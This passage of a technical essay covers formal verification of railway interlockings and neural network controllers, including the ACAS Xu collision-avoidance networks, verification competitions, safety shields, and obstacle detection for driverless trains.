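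Some of the Indian recommendations cover the period after the work, when an assumption may already be false without anyone knowing. According to Frontline, the inquiry found that the crossover at Balasore had repeatedly behaved unusually, and that signalling staff could have traced the false feed if the station master had told them. A year earlier, wrong wiring and a cable fault had sent a train onto the wrong route at another station in the same division. The Commission wants station masters to know which indications on their panels can reveal a fault. It also wants separate logs of the physical relays and the trackside equipment, so that engineers can compare them for mismatches. Officials told Frontline that station masters were already overburdened, which is a good reason to automate the comparison.

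In the long term, the Commission proposes connecting signals and points to the electronic interlocking by optical fibre, without the relays in between. The assumption $D_N \to N$ would still be needed, but there would be fewer places where a technician could make it false. India's railways were still testing such connections when the Commission published its abstract.

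## ACAS Xu: properties proven of a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions

In all the railway cases, people wrote the interlocking's logic, so a prover had something intelligible to check. Researchers have also proved properties of some learned controllers, even though nobody wrote their logic. Much of that work concerns ACAS Xu, a system under development for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions.

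ACAS Xu tracks one nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and advises its own aircraft, the *ownship*, whether to turn. Its designers precomputed the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That may be too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts their total size at less than 3 megabytes. The networks are an early prototype, so a fault in them is not evidence of a fault in any aircraft now flying.

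The system picks one of the 45 networks according to its previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). That network then takes five numbers:

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | $\rho$ | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | $\theta$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
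| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | $\psi$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| Ownship's speed | $v_{\text{own}}$ | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | $v_{\text{int}}$ | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

It outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

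Each network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it and is said to be *on*. Otherwise, the neuron outputs zero and is *off*. The function that turns the sum into the output is called a *ReLU*.

The ACAS Xu network is closer to an interlocking than almost any other learned controller. It has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, its weights stay fixed after training, and the original table shows what advice it should give.

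### Proving a property case by case

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input $x$, two neurons and one output:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

The network computes the absolute value of $x$. They describe its output as always identical to its input, but that is true only if the input isn't negative. For $x = -1$, the output is 1.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that if $x$ lies between $-1$ and $0.5$, then $y$ is at most 1. As in SAT solving, the prover looks for a violation, here an $x$ in that range with $y > 1$. Each neuron is on or off, which gives four cases:

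| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | $0 \le x \le 0.5$ | $y = x$, at most 0.5 |
| off | on | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $y = -x$, at most 1 |
| on | on | $x = 0$ | $y = 0$ |
| off | off | $x = 0$ | $y = 0$ |

None of the cases allows an output above 1, so the property holds. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly even when it is large. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there can be up to $2^{300}$ cases (about $2 \times 10^{90}$), one for each on/off pattern, which is too many to check one by one.

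Reluplex, whose name combines ReLU with the simplex algorithm for linear problems, avoids most of these cases:

1. It writes the network as linear equations, then adds the permitted input ranges and the negation of the property.
2. It looks for numbers that fit the equations and ranges. During this search, a neuron's output may temporarily disagree with its sum.
3. It repairs these disagreements one at a time. If none remain, it has found a counterexample.
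4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into one case with that neuron on and another with it off.
5. In each case, it works out narrower ranges for the other neurons. If the ranges contradict each other, the case is closed. Closing every case proves the property.

The narrower ranges make many splits unnecessary. In the two-neuron network, if $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the first neuron must be on and the second off, so neither needs splitting. A neuron is *stable* if it stays on or stays off for every permitted input. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the neurons in an ACAS Xu network, the on/off states of all the others were determined.

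They compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple searches, with a limit of four hours each. The best of the five finished three searches. Reluplex finished all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing how to build a network that imitates any formula of a standard SAT problem. Checking an interlocking's Boolean program is a SAT problem too, so success in both fields depends on real systems being easier to check than the worst case.

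### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One says that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the advice is never "clear of conflict". In symbols, with $s$ for a score:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1500 \le \rho \le 1800 \;\land\; |\theta| \le 0.06 \;\land\; \psi \ge 3.10 \;\land\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980 \;\land\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960\\
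&\qquad \to\; s_{\text{clear}} > \text{lowest score}
\end{aligned}
$$

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether. It needed about 1,240 splits per network.

Another property concerns a single network, which the system uses when it has just advised a weak left turn and the vertical separation is large. If the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, the network should advise either a weak left turn again or nothing:

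$$
\begin{aligned}
&-\pi \le \theta \le -0.75\pi \;\land\; |\psi| \le 0.1 \;\land\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 600 \;\land\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 600\\
&\qquad \to\; s_{\text{clear}} \text{ or } s_{\text{weak left}} \text{ is the lowest score}
\end{aligned}
$$

After 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input for which the network's advice differs from the table's. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the researchers expected to fix it by retraining. Retraining is less targeted than adding a missing condition to a signal's equation, because it can change every weight. The researchers then have to repeat every earlier proof about that network.

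Some other results were incomplete. Reluplex took more than four and a half days to prove, for 41 networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when a slow intruder is far away, and it timed out on four more. It also did not determine whether a network ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

One property turned out to be stricter than necessary. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the *worst* option when a slow intruder is far away, and it failed for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. British signalling engineers make similar judgements about intended violations, but they can consult a written principle and someone who knows the station.

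### Correct advice that comes too late

The proof about head-on encounters gives little assurance that the aircraft will not collide. The property covers aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than 3 degrees. The network correctly does not advise "clear of conflict", but by then no turn can help. Whether the aircraft get that close depends on the earlier advice and on how the aircraft responded to it.

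To settle that question, someone has to analyse the closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did so for almost the full range of speeds and directions, using a search that runs backwards from danger, as Alstom's tool for British site data does:

1. They add a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before a network runs. All situations in one grid cell then get the same advice, so a single run of the network settles the whole cell.
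2. They define a near-collision as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left, and divide all near-collisions into 1,267,200 small regions.
3. For each region, they compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep only the cells in which the network would have given the advice that leads there.
4. They repeat this second by second. If no earlier positions remain, that near-collision cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system has not yet begun to act, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.

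The rounding changes the system, so Bak and Tran replay each near-collision on the original networks. If it disappears, they make the grid finer and search again.

The first unsafe encounters appeared within a minute, and they were also unsafe without rounding. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. A longer range might fix this. In a more troubling encounter, an intruder is catching up from behind and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path. A system like this could reduce total collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

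In a third encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, at the moment the intruder's direction passes from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both values mean straight behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the fault lies in how people chose to encode direction as an input, not in the network's weights.

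### Ideal aircraft and ideal pilots

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows all advice exactly and immediately. These assumptions strengthen the negative result, because a failure under these conditions cannot be due to a noisy sensor or a slow pilot.

The same assumptions weaken a positive result. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. That guarantee could fail with real sensors and pilots. It could also fail with the original networks, because the proof covers only the rounded version. The model also checks for near-collisions only once a second, and at these speeds two aircraft can pass within 500 feet of each other and separate again between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended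 to continuous time. The proof is also limited to speeds faster than an airliner cruises, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a counterexample in the original system.

They also measured how often random simulation finds these failures. In batches of 1.5 million encounters where the altitude difference stayed at zero, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations with a changing altitude difference, the fastest ownship in any near-collision was flying at 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second. Random sampling finds common failures but can easily miss unusual ones, as with the simulated days at Braine l'Alleud.

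### What the tools could verify by 2026

Verification of single networks has become much faster since 2017. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tracks the progress. In 2025, eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools decided all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and one of the ten original properties, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The limit was 116 seconds per combination. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. At least 35 of the failures must concern the property about the worst option, whose violation the researchers had already accepted.

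The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, starts by computing a range for every neuron. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron outputs at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so this rough calculation allows an output of 1.5 and doesn't prove the limit of 1. The tool then splits the problem into cases. The output is at most 1 when $x$ is negative and at most 0.5 when $x$ is positive, so two cases are enough to prove the limit. Graphics processors can handle large numbers of such cases at once.

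| Networks | Parameters | Cases decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifier for TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as the number of states was for the Danish layouts. What the engineer asks matters more. For the three kinds of image network in the table, the property is *local robustness*, which says that small changes to one particular input $x$ don't change the network's answer:

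$$\text{every component of } x' \text{ is within } \delta \text{ of } x \;\to\; \text{answer}(x') = \text{answer}(x)$$

Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of an ACAS Xu network at five input points. At one of them, Reluplex proved robustness for $\delta = 0.01$ in 6 seconds but took four hours for $\delta = 0.1$. At another, it found an input within 0.05 that changed the network's answer and proved that there was none within 0.025.

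Local robustness is popular because it needs no definition of the right answer, but this also means that a robust answer can be wrong. A network that misreads a picture can misread every nearby picture in the same way and pass the test. Each proof also covers only the inputs close to one chosen input. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a version for all inputs by comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only with small networks.

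### Can the answers be trusted?

VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. In 2026 the organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool.

False proofs are harder to detect than false violations, as they were at Hoorn-Kersenboogerd. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have found a better method, or it may have a bug. The competition's organisers could hardly tell which, because the people who proposed these cases had removed most of those with counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers want to require written proofs that a separate program could check, as RATP's tools do in Paris.

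The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded wrong answers. Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anyone can run the network to test a counterexample that Vibecheck finds, but Vibecheck's proofs depend on AI-written code, so a separate proof checker would be especially useful.

Rounding errors are another reason a proof about a network may not hold on the computer that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and different computers may round differently. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used to judge counterexamples, but they acknowledge that the verdict can depend on such details for inputs very close to a boundary. An interlocking program that uses only yes/no values doesn't have this problem because it does no rounding.

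### Closed-loop proofs and their time limits

Proofs about closed loops are still much more limited. The usual method starts from a range of states and computes, at each step, a region that is certain to contain every state the system could be in. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) sets out, if none of these regions touches a forbidden state and one lies entirely within the goal, the controller is proved to avoid the forbidden states and reach its goal. The controllers in the paper's tests have 20 to 100 neurons per layer. The regions are usually larger than they need to be, and the excess can grow with every step.

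*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which such tools are tested on 12 problems, including a car that keeps its distance and a robot that avoids an obstacle. The proofs cover from under half a second to 40 seconds of operation. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took about three seconds to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. For a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds, the regions CORA computed grew so large that it could prove nothing, although the simulations looked stable.

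One of the problems is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. That aircraft is descending from about 130 feet above an intruder and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that it does if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same network and encounter, CORA found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, so whether the system is safe depends on the assumption about the pilot.

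Interlockings and aircraft both have to be safe for as long as they operate. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes an attempt to prove a property without a time limit, because a gliding drone can stay in the air indefinitely. None of the available tools could express that property, so the researchers had to split the task into two simpler ones, one that left out the drone's overall motion and one that had a time limit.

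Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer showed how to remove the time limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that says which actions are permitted in each situation, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever. A network verifier then only has to show that the network obeys the rule, which is a property of a single run of the network. They proved that vertical collision avoidance is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, they mapped all the regions where the networks break the rule.

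SafeCap divides the work similarly, but its signalling principles rest on experience, while the control envelope has its own proof. That proof still assumes a model of how aircraft move and pilots respond. The same kind of rule can also serve as a shield that blocks forbidden actions while the system runs.

### Training a property that every step preserves

"The aircraft are at least 500 feet apart" is not an inductive invariant, because it can be true now and false a second later, whatever the network advises. An inductive invariant that guarantees this separation could hold only in situations from which the network's later advice keeps the aircraft apart. Nobody trained the ACAS Xu networks to have one. Bak and Tran's counterexamples rule out one that covers every starting situation, because some of those lead to a near-collision. Interlockings were easier in this respect because, as Eisner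 found, most of their safety properties held even in states the station could never reach.

Researchers can, however, train a network to supply the invariant. A *safety certificate* is a function $V$ that gives every state $x$ a number. If $V(x) \le 0$ marks the states that count as safe, and $f(x)$ is the next state under the controller, a verifier has to prove two things:

$$V(x) \le 0 \to x \text{ is allowed} \qquad\qquad V(x) \le 0 \to V(f(x)) \le 0$$

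Together they mean a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it. The argument is the same as for the small railway junction, except that nobody has to think of the invariant. As with the Danish invariants, a bad guess only makes the proof fail.

In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 12 certificates in a set called cersyve, finding six valid and six invalid. The set pairs preliminary certificates with improved versions, so the even split may be because only the improved ones were valid, but Ladner and colleagues don't say so. Another set concerns a small drone whose controller was trained jointly with a *Lyapunov function*, a number that must keep falling as the drone settles into a stable position. Two tools decided all 80 cases in that set, proving 68 of them.

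These systems are small. The cersyve certificates have between two and six state variables, and the verifier has to cover every combination of their values within fixed limits. The drone example also models the drone's motion with a neural network trained to approximate the physics, a weakness that no interlocking proof has. If that approximation is poor somewhere, the real drone can be unstable even though the proof is correct.

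### Dependence on few variables

It helps a great deal that an ACAS Xu network has few inputs, because Bak and Tran's grid would be impossibly large with hundreds of them. Large interlockings were manageable partly because a property depends on nearby track and signals. In an ACAS Xu network, each neuron takes the output of every neuron in the previous layer, so the cone of influence of each score is the whole network and slicing would remove nothing.

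A narrow question can make up for this. The VGG16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel varies, most neurons probably stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few cases to consider. The proof is valid because the fixed inputs are part of the property, unlike in Eisner's search for faults, but it covers very little.

Whether neurons are stable depends on a network's particular weights, not only on what it computes. A program called ReluSplitter can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but has fewer stable neurons and is harder to verify. In a set of 120 cases that mixed original and rewritten networks, some of them from ACAS Xu, two verification tools solved all 120, while a deliberately simple one solved 52.

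Training can also make a controller faster to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for the robot that avoids an obstacle, both with two layers of 64 neurons. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single states, and the other on whole sets of neighbouring states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. This is only one pair of controllers, but the difference is large.

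For harder tasks, such training makes networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers that their developer trained specifically to make proofs possible. One has to withstand changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of each colour. It classifies 57% of its test pictures correctly, and for 35% of all test pictures there is also a proof that no such change alters the correct answer. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 95% of the same pictures correctly, but without any such guarantee.

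## Driverless trains: learned perception behind a proven checker

If a separate component could make a neural network's mistakes harmless, nobody would need to prove anything about the network. Railways have relied on this arrangement since the first mechanical interlockings, with a signaller in the network's place. Signallers get tired or forget a train, but the interlocking blocks their dangerous requests.

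### A learned scheduler in the signaller's place

*Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI scheduler that would suggest how to route trains around a broken-down train. Its first versions would only advise a human signaller. Suppose instead that it sends requests straight to the interlocking of the small junction, where a single line splits into tracks 1 and 2.

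The arrival route to track 1 is locked, the points are locked to the right, and a train is approaching on a green signal. The train on track 2 is late, so the scheduler requests its departure route, which needs the points to the left. The interlocking refuses because the arrival route has reserved the points, so they stay where they are and the departure signal stays red. Once the arriving train has cleared the points, the scheduler can repeat the request and the interlocking will grant it.

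The proof that the two routes are never locked at the same time still holds, because it covers every possible request from any sender. It would hold even if the scheduler had billions of parameters or picked its requests at random.

A *shield* is a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the proposed action, $u_0$ the fallback and $f(x,u)$ the next state. If $C(x,u)$ means that the shield accepts $u$, the proof needs an invariant $I$ for which

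$$I(x) \land C(x,u) \to I(f(x,u)) \qquad\qquad I(x) \to I(f(x,u_0))$$

Accepted actions preserve the invariant, and so does the fallback, which at the junction means leaving the points and signals as they are. The learned component does not appear in either formula.

The European software standard EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), calls such a component a *safety bag*, an independent monitoring computer, built to a different specification, that keeps the main computer's actions "safe, not necessarily correct". A scheduler that made only conflicting requests would bring the station to a standstill without violating any proven property. The interlocking would also let it send a train the wrong way if the route was free, and Seisenberger and colleagues point out that it may then take some time to bring the train back.

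### What a shield needs

This junction meets several conditions that other systems may not. One is that every action has to pass through the shield. At Stockley Junction, the interlocking refused a route but moved the points for it anyway, so one action escaped the check. A software agent with general access to a computer has far more ways to act than a signaller.

The shield must also be able to detect the danger using measurements that engineers can trust. An interlocking gets these from track detectors and from circuits that report the position of the points, and a single false indication was enough to defeat the one at Balasore.

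A shield needs a safe action to fall back on. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Even for a train, stopping can be wrong. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority EPSF, gives a simplified example. Its train brakes if it detects a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speeds up to the permitted maximum if it detects smoke, presumably to get away from a fire. A shield that can only brake would stop this train in the smoke.

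Finally, the shield needs enough time to intervene. An interlocking checks a route before it lets a train in, so it can take as long as it needs. Obstacle detection has to work at a distance. If a train travels at speed $v$, reacts after time $t$ and brakes at a rate $b$, it must detect an obstacle at a distance of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A train travelling at 160 km/h needs about 1,030 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 1 m/s². A car braking at 8 m/s² from the same speed needs about 170 metres. In a camera image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 40 degrees, a person 1,030 metres away is about three pixels across. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) gives the need to detect obstacles at long range as one reason obstacle detection is less developed for trains than for cars. Another is that road datasets contain few fallen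 trees and rocks.

### A person on the track

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, when lines opened in Kobe and Lille. Boucault and colleagues explain that these metros need special communication equipment on the trains and along the track. Autonomous trains are meant to run on existing lines without this equipment, so they must read trackside signals and watch for obstacles, as a driver does. The German research project safe.trAIn assumes in its 2025 keynote slides that only machine learning can detect obstacles.

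To prove that a person detector works, engineers would need to define a person in terms of pixels, for every posture, kind of clothing, distance and type of weather. According to EN 50716, machine learning is valuable where engineers cannot fully specify the requirements with truth tables or Boolean logic. Engineers therefore use a network because they lack a full specification, and without one they have no property to prove.

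A shield doesn't solve this problem, because it must detect a person on the track before it can stop the train for them. If written rules could do that reliably, nobody would need the network. If the shield uses a second network, that network lacks a proof too. Proofs of local robustness would not help, because a robust answer can still be wrong.

Engineers could define the hazard more simply, as any solid object in the space the train is about to pass through, because the train does not need to distinguish a person from a rock to brake. A laser scanner can measure such objects, but it would have to do so from a kilometre away without stopping the train for every bird or plastic bag.

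### Siemens: an argument from known weaknesses

In the safe.trAIn project, Siemens worked on the safety argument for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with a neural network. The argument, described in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), starts from a list of 22 known weaknesses of AI systems, such as inaccurate training labels or a lack of robustness. If the engineers can show that they have dealt with every weakness on the list, they conclude that the detector is acceptably safe.

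For each weakness, the engineers work out what it means for this train. Robustness, for instance, has to include fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory. They then write a checkable requirement, if possible with a numerical threshold, and decide at which stage of development to collect the evidence. After an independent assessment, the train may enter service, and its operators keep monitoring it.

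| Type of evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Measurements on the data and the network | Checks of labels and of how the data is divided, training curves, robustness tests |
| Documents and reviews | Choice of data sources, performance requirements, design decisions |
| Tests on equipment | Response time on the train's own computer, runs on a test track, running the detector during normal service without letting it control the train |

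Zeller and Schnitzer describe ways to deal with 17 of the 22 weaknesses. The project could not demonstrate a solution for four others:

- **Synthetic data:** Nobody has shown convincingly that artificial pictures are close enough to real ones.
- **Corner cases:** The engineers need a way to find the unusual situations, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike anything in the training data.
- **Uncertainty:** The project did not address how to measure and monitor the network's uncertainty.
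- **Data drift:** Methods exist for detecting that conditions have changed since training, but the project had not applied them to the train.

These gaps are serious because most of them concern situations that the data covers poorly, and people rarely appear on railway lines. A detector could pass every other check and still fail in one of these situations.

The researchers excluded the remaining weakness, that the meaning of the data changes over time, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That is reasonable for people, but Boucault and colleagues warn that other parts of the scene can change beyond what a network has learned, for example when a railway introduces a new signal housing.

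Even without the gaps, the argument would be weaker than an interlocking proof, because it covers only the causes of failure on a list, whereas a proof covers every input the model permits. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists are not claimed to be complete. They also leave the thresholds to expert judgement, because it may be unclear how much a weakness affects the safety of the whole train. The project produced and assessed an example safety case of limited scope, not one for a train in service.

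The argument also depends on a description of the conditions in which the train may run, called the *operational design domain*. Like an environment assumption, this description can be wrong or incomplete. The train must also notice when it leaves the domain, and Boucault and colleagues leave open whether a learned system can safely judge for itself that there is too much fog.

### A shunting yard with a shield and a checker

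*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) tests how far written safeguards can protect a train from the mistakes of a real neural network. In its example, supplied by Hitachi, a train drives itself through a small shunting yard and has to obey the signals. Detecting signals is easier than detecting people, because signals come in a few designs and stand in known places.

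A network called YOLOv8 finds the signals in camera pictures. An ordinary program steers the train. The researchers had formally verified the steering in earlier work, assuming that the perception was perfect. They now added two safeguards:

- The *shield* has a map of the signals. It ignores any signal that the network reports somewhere else. If the network reports no signal where there should be one, the shield stops the train in front of it.
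- The *certificate checker* examines the part of the picture in which the network found a signal. It is a conventional program that looks for expected features, such as contours, and rejects the detection if it can't find them.

At each step, the simulation draws a random picture that matches the train's position and the state of the signals. The train then has a 75% chance of moving forward. Otherwise, something in the surroundings changes, such as a signal. A run ends when a dangerous situation occurs or the train can go no further. The researchers simulated 500 runs for each combination. Distances are in the simulation's own units.

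| Shield | Checker | Runs without danger | Distance travelled | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none |
| no | yes | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| yes | no | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| yes | yes | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

Without safeguards, the train was safe in every run, but only because it soon stopped for a stop signal that didn't exist. Either safeguard prevented these false stops, but the train then got far enough to reach real signals and sometimes ran past them.

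The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones. Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) explain that a train is in danger both if it detects permission to proceed that nobody has given and if it misses a stop signal. A checker that discards doubtful detections protects against the first mistake but makes the second more likely.

This is why the train was less safe with both safeguards than with the shield alone. When the researchers inspected the runs, they found the following sequence:

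1. A signal gives permission to proceed. The network detects it correctly and the checker accepts the detection.
2. The signal changes to stop.
3. The network detects the stop signal, but the checker wrongly rejects it.
4. The shield doesn't intervene, because it looks only for signals that the network has failed to report at all, and this one has already been reported.
5. The train runs past the stop signal.

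When the researchers exempted stop signals from the checker, 80.4% of runs were free of danger, and chance could explain the difference from 82.8%. The checker therefore seems to have done most of its harm by wrongly rejecting stop signals. Even the best combination that let the train move was dangerous in about one run in six, which the researchers attribute to an imperfect network and to signals it missed. The steering program remained correct in all these runs, but the assumption that its inputs were correct did not hold.

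The percentages are a poor guide to a real yard. The surroundings change in a quarter of the simulation's steps, so signals probably change to stop in front of the train far more often than in practice. The failures appear to occur because the shield treats a permission as valid until the network reports otherwise. A stricter shield could stop the train unless it had a fresh, confirmed permission at every step. Missing a stop signal would then do no harm, and the only dangerous error would be misreading one as permission. However, the train would make many unnecessary stops, because the checker often rejected correct detections.

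### ClearSy: checking the rails instead of the obstacle

ClearSy, the French company behind the Flushing and Octys proofs, has proposed a checker for obstacle detection itself. The company did the study for the International Union of Railways (UIC), whose safety director presented it as Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*. The design avoids the question of what an obstacle looks like and asks whether the rails are visible:

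1. A neural network receives a picture from a front camera and proposes the path of the free track ahead.
2. A *safety controller*, which contains no machine learning, looks for the edges of the rails along that path in the picture from a second camera.
3. The controller checks that the two lines have the geometry of parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with realistic curves and slopes.
4. The controller calculates how far the path extends and reports this distance to the train. If it cannot confirm a free track, it reports zero.

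The property to be proved is that the reported distance is always shorter than the real free distance:

$$d_{\text{reported}} < d_{\text{free}}$$

The idea resembles the proof checkers used in Paris, because confirming a proposed path is easier than finding one. If the controller works, a poor network only causes delays. The trial network reached only about 90% accuracy after training on 650 pictures from a train simulator game.

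The argument rests on an explicit assumption that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart. If a car or a fallen tree covers the rails, the controller should find no edges there. The reported distance then ends in front of the obstacle, even if the network's path mistakenly goes straight through it.

A person can stand on the track without covering the rails. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the middle of the track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands midway between the rails at distance $d$. The rails seem to converge in the distance, so the person's body is wide enough to cover them only beyond $2.9d$:

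$$\frac{1.435/2}{0.5/2}\,d \approx 2.9\,d$$

But the body is tall enough to cover the ground only up to

$$\frac{3}{3-1.7}\,d \approx 2.3\,d$$

The person therefore hides neither rail at any distance. The rails still appear parallel and correctly spaced, so the published checks would accept a path that continues past the person. A child, or someone lying between the rails, would hide even less. A train is also much wider than its track, so it can hit someone standing beside the rails.

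The network might stop its path at the person's feet, but then safety depends on the network. This contradicts the claim in ClearSy's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) that safety relies "solely on the controller". The published controller can establish that rails are visible, which doesn't guarantee that the track is free. Engineers could add a rule for the space between and beside the rails, but they would again have to define what may appear there. No check of a single picture can rule out that someone steps onto the track a moment later.

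ClearSy has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells a computing platform for safety-critical systems and makes Atelier B, a tool for the B method. ClearSy's earlier post, *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025), says the method has been "successfully applied" to detecting a track free of obstacles. Henon's slides describe the work more cautiously, as a proof of concept and "no product". Lecomte's paper on developing the controller with the B method, *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (2025), says that industrial use needs further work, and it does not address full certification.

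On the Flushing line, ClearSy's engineers found a danger by comparing their written assumptions with the real railway. The assumption about parallel lines does not match real railways.

### How much testing would be enough

Given current research, Boucault and colleagues do not expect a formal proof that a learned detector is accurate, and they assume that at least part of the safety case will be statistical. They also stress that the authority approves a whole vehicle, never an algorithm alone, so a detector's mistakes matter only if they change what the train does. In their example, mistaking a person for a tree is harmless because the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train accelerate towards them.

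The amount of testing depends on the required safety integrity level (SIL). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the permitted rate of dangerous failures for each level. The rate must be below $10^{-8}$ per hour at SIL 4 and below $10^{-5}$ per hour at SIL 1. The paper contrasts these figures with the typical accuracy target for AI models, which is 80–99%. The difference is enormous, although the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable, because a mistake in one picture may not matter if the next picture corrects it.

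If a system runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/T$ per hour. Showing a rate below $10^{-8}$ takes 300 million hours, or 1,000 trains running day and night for 34 years. Showing a rate below $10^{-5}$ takes 300,000 hours, which 34 trains could complete in a year. Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, explain that the required safety level depends on the consequences of a failure and on what other protection exists. Statistical evidence could therefore be practical for a detector that backs up other safeguards, but hardly for one that has to meet SIL 4 alone.

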